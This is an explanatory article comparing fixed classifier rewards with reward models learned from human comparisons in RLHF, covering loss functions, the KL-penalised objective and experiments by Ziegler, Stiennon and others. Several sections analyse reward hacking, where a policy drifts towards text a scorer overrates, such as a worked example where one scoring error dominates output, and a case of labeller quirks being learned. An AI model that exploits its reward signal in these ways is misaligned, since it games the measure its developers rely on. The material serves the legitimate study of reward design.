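# Fixed classifier rewards and reward models learned from human comparisons

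## What are the two kinds of reward, and when was each used?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of text, much of it from the web, so it also reproduces the web's insults, mistakes and non-answers. They usually then train it again to make some kinds of output more probable and others less.

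Reinforcement learning is one way of doing this. The model continues some opening text, called the prompt. A scorer gives the continuation a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward text more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible continuation of a prompt a probability.

The scorer may be a text classifier, a model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as toxic or positive in sentiment. A classifier supplies a fixed classifier reward if it was built earlier for another purpose and stays unchanged while the policy trains. The scorer may instead be a learned reward model. To build one, developers show people several outputs for the same prompt, record which one they judge best, and train a model to predict those choices. Each human judgement is a comparison,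 and training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Fixed classifiers and learned reward models are both trained on human labels. They differ in whose text people labelled (comments on internet forums or the policy's own outputs), what question people answered (is this toxic, or which of these is better), who set the criterion, and whether anyone updates the model as the policy changes.

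Suppose a model is asked "Why does my bread never rise?" and could answer either "Because you're an idiot and your yeast is dead" or "Bread is a wonderful food that people everywhere enjoy." A toxicity classifier scores only rudeness, so a policy rewarded for low toxicity should drift towards the second answer, which doesn't help the baker. A reward model also gives each text a single number, but it is trained to match people's choices, so the first answer gets the higher reward only if most labellers would accept the insult to get the diagnosis. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert draws the same contrast more generally, between standard reinforcement learning, where the environment fixes the reward, and RLHF, where developers learn it from preferences and so have some control over it.

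### Where the labels come from

Perspective API is the classifier that appears most often in this history. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it since 2017 as a free hosted service. A program sends it a short text and receives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". Jigsaw meant the scores for publishers, moderators and readers of comment sections. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review written after Jigsaw announced that it would close the service at the end of 2026.

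According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. People wrote these comments to other people, whereas the policy writes the texts used to train a learned reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's GPT-2 produced four continuations of each prompt and a hired labeller picked the best.

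There is a little direct evidence that the source of the text matters. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents by hand, and the team also judged 100 GPT-2 passages. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents (correlation 0.83) but on only 80% of the GPT-2 passages (correlation 0.65). The samples are small, but the direction of the drop is what one would expect when a detector for comment threads scores machine text.

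The question put to labellers also differs. For Perspective, people rated comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy", according to an archived copy of Perspective API's page. In 2019, Jigsaw released a related public dataset of 1,804,874 forum comments, each with the fraction of raters who found it toxic. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained their own classifier on this dataset in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters said so and as non-toxic only if none did. This gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments for training. They excluded the nearly 400,000 borderline comments that only a minority of raters found toxic.

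Comparisons don't need a threshold, since the labeller only has to say which text is better. Ziegler and colleagues chose them partly because people had trouble scoring texts consistently on a fine-grained absolute scale. Comparisons are still noisy. On sentiment and one of the summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

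A team that uses Perspective as its reward adopts Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which differs slightly from Jigsaw's published definition. Under that definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators require only one of these properties.

With a learned reward model, the developers and their labellers both shape the criterion, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, screened them and wrote them detailed instructions. The developers could change the criterion by changing these instructions, and the labellers put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data but truthfulness and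 harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not "human values" in general.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better of two responses, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response. This behaviour could include toxic language or help with crimes such as bank robbery, so the comparisons covered toxicity among other harms.

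Labellers may not apply the developers' intended criterion even when given instructions. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelling company written instructions and about 100 worked examples, but agreed with its labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment task.

Whether the scorer is updated is the least clear-cut difference between the two kinds of reward. A learned reward model can be retrained on fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and Anthropic did this roughly every week. But Ziegler and colleagues also ran an offline version, in which they collected all the labels from the original model's outputs and did not retrain the reward model afterwards. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT allowed repeated rounds, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A reward model that is never retrained still counts as learned here, because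 people judged outputs for the task at hand.

"Fixed" means only that the people training the policy do not update the classifier in response to it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which a later version of the service changed the labels of about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Jigsaw could therefore change the reward for a team using the hosted service, for reasons unrelated to that team's policy.

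### From word overlap to assistants

Reinforcement learning on text began with formulas, before either kind of scorer was used. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper by Ranzato, Chopra and two colleagues at Facebook, used two formulas that compare an output with a reference text, normally written by a person. BLEU, a standard measure for translation, calculates the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, common in summarisation, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

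Ranzato and colleagues' reason for using reinforcement learning also applies to the later work. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict one word at a time, but BLEU scores a whole passage and has no derivative that could be used to adjust the model. Reinforcement learning requires only the score. However, it works poorly on an untrained model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 to the tenth power possible ten-word sentences, so a model that writes at random will almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model that could already write, as did all the later language systems described here.

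Researchers later used other rewards. In their survey of earlier work, Ziegler and colleagues list detectors of story events, used in 2018, and models of coherence learned from existing text, used in 2018 and 2019. The coherence models closely resemble the fixed classifier reward.

During the same period, researchers were developing ways to learn from people's judgements, mostly for tasks that did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers while the policy was still training, and the person continued to compare new clips. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip,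 a behaviour for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. The paper cites earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to 2011.

In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano, trained GPT-2 with rewards learned from human comparisons. The tasks were continuing passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and summarising news articles and Reddit posts. They also trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, which they used in place of the human labeller in a controlled test and as an alternative to the reward learned from comparisons. Their paper, usually taken as the start of RLHF for language models, therefore used both kinds of reward.

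*RealToxicityPrompts*, published a year later, is a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing how readily a language model produces toxic text. Gehman and colleagues drew sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A tester has the model continue each prompt 25 times and scores the continuations with Perspective, recording the highest score and whether any continuation reached 0.5. GPT-2 reached 0.5 at least once for 48% of the non-toxic prompts.

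The remedies that Gehman and colleagues tried included further training on non-toxic text, a list of banned words, and a method named PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model word by word as it writes. None of them was reinforcement learning. The clearest cases of reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier came in 2022, in the same few months as the best-known RLHF systems:

| Month in 2022 | Work | Source of the reward |
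|---|---|---|
| February | Faal and colleagues | Classifier trained on forum comments |
| March | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Reward model trained on rankings of 4 to 9 outputs |
| April | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic's assistant) | Reward model trained on choices between two responses |
| May | Quark | Perspective API; a sentiment classifier for a second task |

The last of these, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), used Perspective's score directly as the reward, inverted so that 1 meant non-toxic. The terms used at the time don't reliably distinguish the two approaches. For example, Faal and colleagues call their classifier a "reward model", although it was trained on labelled forum comments, not on human comparisons of the policy's outputs.

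Some work on classifier rewards also borrowed methods from work on human comparisons. Lu and colleagues cite InstructGPT and followed its training method for one of their baselines. Faal and colleagues used almost the same rule as Ziegler and colleagues for adjusting the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. "Pre-RLHF" is a fair label for what was common before comparisons became the standard, but it doesn't describe the order of invention, because work on learning from human judgements was already several years old when these toxicity experiments appeared.

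The label can mislead even as a description of common practice, because toxicity classifiers were never mainly used to reward policies. Ouyang and colleagues used Perspective only to test InstructGPT, on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. The survey has no separate category for papers that used it as a reward.

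## How does each turn a text into a score, and what does training do with it?

Fixed classifiers and learned reward models are often built the same way. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts tokens, with a small layer that outputs a score. Faal and colleagues built their toxicity classifier this way from BERT, a 110-million-parameter model designed for reading text. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from GPT-2, the same model they then trained as the policy. In both cases, the new layer starts with random weights and learns from labels. The two procedures differ in the loss, the number that training minimizes.

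### The classifier's loss

Let z be the number that comes out of the new layer. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so p = σ(z) can serve as the probability that a comment is toxic. Each training comment has a label t, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The usual loss is cross-entropy (logarithms here are natural ones):

loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

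Only one of the two terms is non-zero for any comment. For a toxic comment the loss is −log p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Over many comments, the average loss is smallest when p matches the frequency of the label. If 70% of the comments of some sort are labeled "toxic", the best p for them is 0.7. The output can therefore be read as a probability, at least for text like the training text.

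A team that wants to use the classifier as a reward then has to choose between the probability p that the text is acceptable and the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 of being non-toxic. Their log odds are 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91. On the probability scale, the step from the first to the second is worth 0.09 and the next step only 0.009. On the log-odds scale, the two steps are worth 2.40 and 2.31, so a policy gains almost as much from the second step as from the first, even though the text was already very likely to be non-toxic.

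The probability scale is just as flat at the other end, where a continuation that improves from 0.001 to 0.01 also gains only 0.009. That is a weak signal for a policy that writes very toxic text. Lu and colleagues used Perspective's 0-to-1 score in *Quark*, while Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds from their sentiment classifier.

### The reward model's loss

A comparison records only which text a person preferred, so the loss has to work on pairs. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a prediction:

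probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A lead of 1 for A means a predicted 73% preference, a lead of 2 means 88% and a lead of 5 means 99.3%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this loss in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for an OpenAI system that summarised Reddit posts. When the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and when it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training on each comparison therefore raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the other's, and changes them more when the reward model had the order wrong.

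The four-way choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected need a slightly longer formula. If the person chose option b:

loss = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y_0)) + exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2)) + exp(r(x, y_3)))]

The fraction is the predicted chance that the person picks b. It is 25% when all four options have equal scores, and 48% when b scores 1 point higher than the other three, which are tied. With only two options, the formula is the same as the pairwise one. The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimising the printed version would train the reward model to give the lowest scores to the options people pick.

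Bradley and Terry's model suits contests in which the same players meet many times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that public chatbot leaderboards use it this way, and that one of them ranked 130 models that had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. A response in a preference dataset, however, typically appears in only one comparison. One match provides almost no information about a player's strength, so the reward model has to infer the score from the text itself, using what it has learned from comparisons of other texts.

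### Where is the line between good and bad?

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that the added number can vary from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, and you can't tell from either score whether the response is acceptable.

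A classifier does have such a line, at a probability of 0.5 (log odds of 0), where it assigns the two labels equal probability. A developer who wants to be stricter can choose another threshold. The line is only as reliable as the probabilities, and Sun and colleagues remark that neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. It also separates texts only by the category in the labels. Still, a team can use a toxicity classifier to judge whether a single reply is toxic, whereas a reward model's scores only show which of two replies is better. For uses such as blocking unsafe outputs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a separate calibration step that converts reward scores into probabilities.

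Some teams choose which score counts as zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0, so a positive score roughly means "better than the average human summary". Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs. Both choices are conventions that the comparisons provide no evidence for.

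The alternative is to ask people for the missing information. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes letting labellers reject all the responses on offer. The rejection option has a fixed score of 0, so a positive score means people would accept the response more often than reject it. The paper tested this on best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With an ordinary reward model, the system kept an unacceptable response more than twice as often at N = 32 as at N = 1. A threshold based on the new score cut these failures by 70%.

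*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists if we can only access it through comparisons, since comparisons may establish only an ordering. Bradley-Terry derives distances from comparisons by assuming that people disagree more often when two texts are close in quality. This is plausible, but labellers may also agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference because it is easy to see, and the reward model will then learn a large gap.

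### What does training do with the score?

Training could simply raise the average score. In practice, developers subtract a KL penalty, for a reason that has to do with both kinds of scorer: the score is reliable only on text similar to what the scorer was trained on. Write ρ(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and π(y|x) for the probability under the policy as it now is. The penalised reward is:

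R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

If the policy has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is 2.3 times β. If the policy has made it less probable, the logarithm is negative and the response earns a bonus. The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model has seen. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues it had a third job. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. (Without it the text degenerated.)

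The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, measured in nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on the sentiment task, so a typical continuation became about 22,000 times as probable as before, or about 1.5 times per token over 24 tokens. They reached the target by adjusting β during training in steps of up to 2%, raising it when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. Faal and colleagues, with their toxicity classifier, allowed 18 nats over at most 20 tokens and adjusted β in steps of up to 1%.

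Both teams trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a batch of continuations, the scorer gives each complete text one number, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from it. PPO then compares the result with the reward expected for that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues trained a second network to predict the expected reward, while Faal and colleagues used the reward of the continuation that the policy produces when it always takes the most probable token. If a continuation did better than expected, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and if it did worse, less probable. PPO also limits each update. In Faal and colleagues' version, changing a probability by more than about 10% in one update brings no further gain. This limit is measured from the previous version of the policy, whereas the KL penalty applies to the whole distance from the starting model.

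For any scorer and any β above zero, there is an exact formula for the policy that PPO is aiming at:

best π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, the policy could improve by moving some probability to it, which would raise the penalty on that response. At the best policy no such move helps, so every response has the same penalised reward. Solving for π gives the formula. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

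A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, but this does no harm during training. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the terms in the formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

### One scoring error

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible continuations. The starting model writes A 70% of the time, B 29% of the time and C 1% of the time. A is ordinary and gets a reward of 0. B is somewhat better and gets 1. C is bad and deserves no more than 0, but the scorer mistakenly gives it 5.

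With a toxicity classifier whose reward is the log odds that a text is harmless, C could be an insult made entirely of polite words, with odds of being harmless that the classifier puts at about 150 times A's. With a reward model, C could be a fluent, confident and false explanation, unlike anything in the comparisons, that the model predicts people will prefer to A 99.3% of the time. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. At β = 1, the three terms are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.29 × 2.72 = 0.79 and 0.01 × 148.4 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

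| | A | B | C (scored by mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Starting probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Best policy at β = 2 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% |

Because of a single scoring error, C, which the starting model wrote one time in a hundred, makes up about half of the output at β = 1 and nearly all of it at β = 0.5. If the scorer had correctly given C a 0, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 would have raised B, the best reply, from 29% to 75% of the output. Lowering β strengthens the effect of every score, whether or not it is correct.

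*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also shows that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At a low β such as 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two texts' probabilities by about 22,000, so the best policy has in effect a single answer. But if two texts have exactly the same reward, their ratio stays where the starting model had it, whatever β is. Training with a toxicity classifier that gave helpful and useless polite replies identical scores would therefore leave the balance between them unchanged. Real classifiers give slightly different scores to almost any two texts, and at a low β those differences are enough to shift the balance.

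Real training also differs from the formula in ways that can protect the policy for a while. PPO learns only from texts that the policy writes. It would soon come across C, which starts at 1%, but it might never find an error on a text that starts at one in a billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that a text with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. PPO is also slow to reach the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward on their classifier task by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After 2 million training continuations, their policy's reward was still well below that estimate at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

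None of this depends on where the scorer came from. The penalised reward that Faal and colleagues used with a toxicity classifier has the same formula as the one that Ziegler and colleagues used with human comparisons, with a different r. PPO receives only a number for each text, without the labels, the labellers or the question they answered. Once developers stop updating a learned reward model, it acts as a fixed classifier does in training, and its errors stay in place while the policy moves towards them. Retraining on new comparisons can change this, but learning from people's preferences does not protect a reward model that nobody retrains.

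### Does the loss matter, or only the order?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the special Bradley-Terry loss. It only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to achieve this. They propose ordinary classification instead. The preferred response in each comparison is labelled "winner" and the other "loser", and a standard classifier is trained on the single responses, ignoring how they were paired. The classifier's log odds then serve as the reward.

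Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less when the labels were noisy, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. Stiennon and colleagues took great care over their labelling, yet their labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Disagreement isn't the same as error, but given these figures, the noisier conditions that Sun and colleagues tested seem the realistic ones.

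The experiments are limited in two ways. The labels came from existing reward models with simulated noise added, not from people, so mistakes were most common where two responses were close in quality. People also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring whatever is easy to check. Sun and colleagues also compared the scorers by best-of-500 sampling, because 12,000 PPO runs would have taken far too much computation. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while PPO with a KL penalty also uses the distances between them, because the formula exponentiates the scores.

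Wang and colleagues show how much the distances between scores can matter. Suppose people would prefer one response to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. Both are very good, and a reward model trained on noisy comparisons can hardly tell them apart reliably. But their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.31, so at β = 1 training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 10. Wang and colleagues propose a different reward, log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. This keeps the responses in the same order but reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01. The new reward rises almost as steeply as the old one below the reference and soon levels off above it, so improving a poor response raises the reward more than improving a good one. When they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 this way, using PPO and Anthropic's data, other language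 models acting as judges preferred its outputs to the starting model's more often for the same KL divergence.

The same goes for the choice between probability and log odds in a classifier. If A, B and C have log odds of 0, 1 and 5, their probabilities of being acceptable are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.993. With these probabilities as the reward, C's share of the policy's outputs rises only to 1.5% at β = 1 and 2.3% at β = 0.5. The flatter scale greatly reduces the error's effect but can't remove it, because C still has the highest score. A developer who sees the policy barely improving will lower β, and C's share then reaches 28% at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05.

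## What happened when the two were tested against each other?

PPO works the same way whichever scorer supplies the reward, so when training the same starting model with two scorers produces different policies, the difference should come mainly from what each scorer gets right and wrong. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy with each kind of reward on the same task and asked people which policy's writing they preferred.

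The task was to continue a passage from a book in a "positive and happy" way. The passages were 32 to 64 tokens long and came from BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction. The policy wrote 24 more tokens, which the researchers cut off at a full stop so that labellers wouldn't have to judge half a sentence. The starting model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with some extra training on BookCorpus.

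One policy got its reward from the sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the other from a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons. In each comparison, a labeller picked the most positive and happy of four continuations generated by the starting model.

For each of 1,024 new passages, three labellers saw two continuations from each policy, in random order, and each picked the best of the four. The majority decided which policy won the passage. The policy trained on comparisons won 77% of the passages, compared with 23% for the classifier-trained policy.

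The policy trained on comparisons also beat the starting model on 88% of passages. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, which its table lists for a different task, writing descriptively.) The paper reports no direct test of the classifier-trained policy against the starting model, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate. The comparison-trained policy's 88% win rate over the starting model corresponds to a lead of 1.99, and its 77% win rate over the classifier-trained policy to a lead of 1.21. That puts the classifier-trained policy 0.78 above the starting model, so it should win about 69% of the time. The classifier probably did make the text happier by the labellers' standard, but much less than the comparisons did.

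### Why did the classifier lose?

The obvious explanation is that happy product reviews differ from happy moments in novels. Reviewers say they like something, while novelists usually show a character being pleased. The paper's samples fit this explanation. In one passage, a woman called Ailia stands up in front of a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued it with "I love this. I love this whole room." The policy trained on human comparisons wrote that Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back.

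The paper prints nine continuations from each policy, three for each of three randomly chosen passages. Seven of the nine from the policy trained on comparisons contain a smile, compared with two from the classifier-trained policy. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the learned reward also partly rewarded something simple, which happened to suit fiction better.

The classifier was also a much smaller network, with 6 layers, whereas the reward model was built from the starting model and had 36. A larger classifier trained on the same Amazon reviews might have narrowed the gap, so the experiment can't separate the effects of better labels and a more capable network.

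The labellers were also told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The classifier had no way of learning this rule, but a bug showed how thoroughly the reward model had learned it. The bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, which trained the policy to minimise reward while staying fluent. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage.

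This rule probably doesn't account for much of the 77%, though. If the two policies were otherwise equal, the classifier-trained policy would have had to write something offensive, and so lose outright, on more than half of all passages. None of its nine printed continuations is offensive.

A more serious worry is that the judges came from the same pool of workers as those who made the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because the policy may have learned the labellers' quirks along with the intended goal. Labellers agreed with one another on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time. (The paper's appendix puts agreement between a researcher and a labeller at 44%, where the main text has 38%.) A shared habit could have produced the result, though random disagreement of this kind can't have, since it pulls any contest towards 50–50. If hurried labellers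 take a smile as a sign of happiness, the reward model learns to reward smiles, the policy writes more of them, and the same labellers then vote for it. Something similar seems to have happened in the paper's summarisation tasks, where labellers strongly preferred policies that mostly copied sentences, possibly because copying is quick to check.

Chance could also have affected the result. With 1,024 passages, the sampling error on 77% is about 1.3 percentage points. But two training runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality, and the researchers left error bars off their charts because they had no estimate of this variation, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty. The policy trained on 5,000 comparisons nearly tied with one trained on 20,000 (48% to 52%) and tied exactly with one whose labels kept arriving during training. Since three runs on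 human comparisons came out about equal, there is indirect evidence that the winner was unlikely to have been just lucky. The classifier, however, had only one policy, and single runs did sometimes go wrong. For example, one policy for the descriptive task performed badly, which the researchers attributed to randomness. The researchers also don't report separately whether the classifier-trained policy was held to the same 10 nats of KL divergence as the others.

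The mismatch between reviews and fiction still looks like the main cause, because the gap is large and the samples show it. The exact figure is less reliable. A cleaner experiment would have the same people label passages of fiction both individually and in comparisons, then train one scorer on each set of labels, keeping the scorers the same size. It would run PPO several times with each scorer and use judges who had not labelled data for either.

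### What if the classifier is the goal?

In a companion experiment in the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the Amazon classifier. Given four continuations, the simulated labeller always picked the one that the classifier scored highest. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a policy. They compared this policy with one trained directly on the classifier, measuring success by the classifier's score. They used a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and ran each version five times.

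With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the policy trained on a learned reward model did nearly as well as the one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The direct version needed a score for each of its 2 million training continuations, so learning from comparisons took far fewer labels. Saving labels was the purpose of the experiment, since the method is meant for goals where each label takes a person's time. The reward model sometimes sped up learning early in training, as Christiano and colleagues had also seen with games and robots. But the final policy was no better, because a reward model trained on a classifier's choices can at best reproduce the classifier's ranking.

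The two experiments used the same classifier as a reward but reached opposite results because they evaluated the policies differently. In one, people compared the results and preferred the policy trained on human comparisons by a wide margin. In the other, the measure was the classifier's own score, so learning from comparisons could only recover indirectly a score that the researchers already had. Learning from comparisons therefore improves the quality of the result only when the available classifier fails to capture the goal.

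Five thousand comparisons by real people were enough, and more brought no clear gain, while the simulated labeller had to supply at least 20,000. This is odd because the simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, and one would expect noisy human labels to require more data. The numbers probably differ because the two experiments set different standards. The simulation measured how close the policy came to the highest classifier score it could have reached, so small errors in the reward model showed up. In the human experiment, people only had to prefer one continuation to another. The smaller model may also have played a part.

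### Word overlap against human judgement

There is a similar comparison in summarisation, where researchers used ROUGE as the fixed reward. ROUGE is a formula, not a classifier, and measures word overlap with a human-written reference.

Averaged over many articles, ROUGE scores rank summarisation systems in much the same order as people do, which made ROUGE seem a reasonable choice. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable score for each individual summary. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked whether ROUGE provides one, using ratings that other researchers had collected the year before. The ratings covered 500 news articles with five summaries each, four by machines and one by a person. Five crowdworkers had rated every summary on a three-point scale.

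For individual summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on the version of ROUGE and the measure of correlation. Böhm and colleagues also counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least halfway between the middle and the top of the scale and it was one of the two best for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 scored as good, 41% met this standard, and more than half of the summaries that met it were not scored as good. So a policy that raises its ROUGE score is often moving towards summaries that people find mediocre.

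Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward on the ratings themselves. They used BERT to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and trained a small network to produce a score from them. One version of the network predicted the rating, while another used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second version generally worked better. They used the learned reward to train summarisation systems, and human evaluators rated the results higher than summaries from systems trained on ROUGE. The learned reward also needs no reference summary, so it can score summaries of articles that nobody has summarised by hand.

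This reward doesn't fit neatly into either category. The ratings came from an existing dataset, and the machine summaries in it were by other systems, not by the policies that Böhm and colleagues went on to train. In those respects it resembles a fixed classifier. It resembles a learned reward model in that people had judged summaries of news articles, which is what the new systems would write. That it still beat ROUGE suggests that labels for the right task can be worth a lot even when they don't come from the policy's own outputs. (ROUGE differs from it in other ways too, so this is only a suggestion.)

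Pasunuru and Bansal had already used a classifier as a reward for summarisation in 2018. They trained an entailment classifier on existing datasets of sentence pairs and rewarded summaries that it judged to follow logically from the reference. Their system set new records on ROUGE, but Böhm and colleagues point out that they ran no human evaluation, so nobody knows whether readers would have preferred the summaries. Another team rewarded summaries for using words that weren't in the article, and people rated these summaries lower than those from the best system trained by imitation alone.

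Stiennon and colleagues ran a comparison that avoids several difficulties of the sentiment test. They had one 1.3-billion-parameter model write up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, picked the best one according to ROUGE or a reward model, and asked people to judge the selected summaries. Nothing is trained after the scorer is built, so neither the luck of a PPO run nor the scale of the scores can affect the result.

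ROUGE did worse than all three reward models. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, the quality of its picks peaked earlier and at a substantially lower level. The test put fairly mild optimization pressure on the scorers. The KL divergence for the best of N samples is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 6.6 nats for 2,048 samples, whereas the team's final PPO policy of the same size was 18 nats from its starting model.

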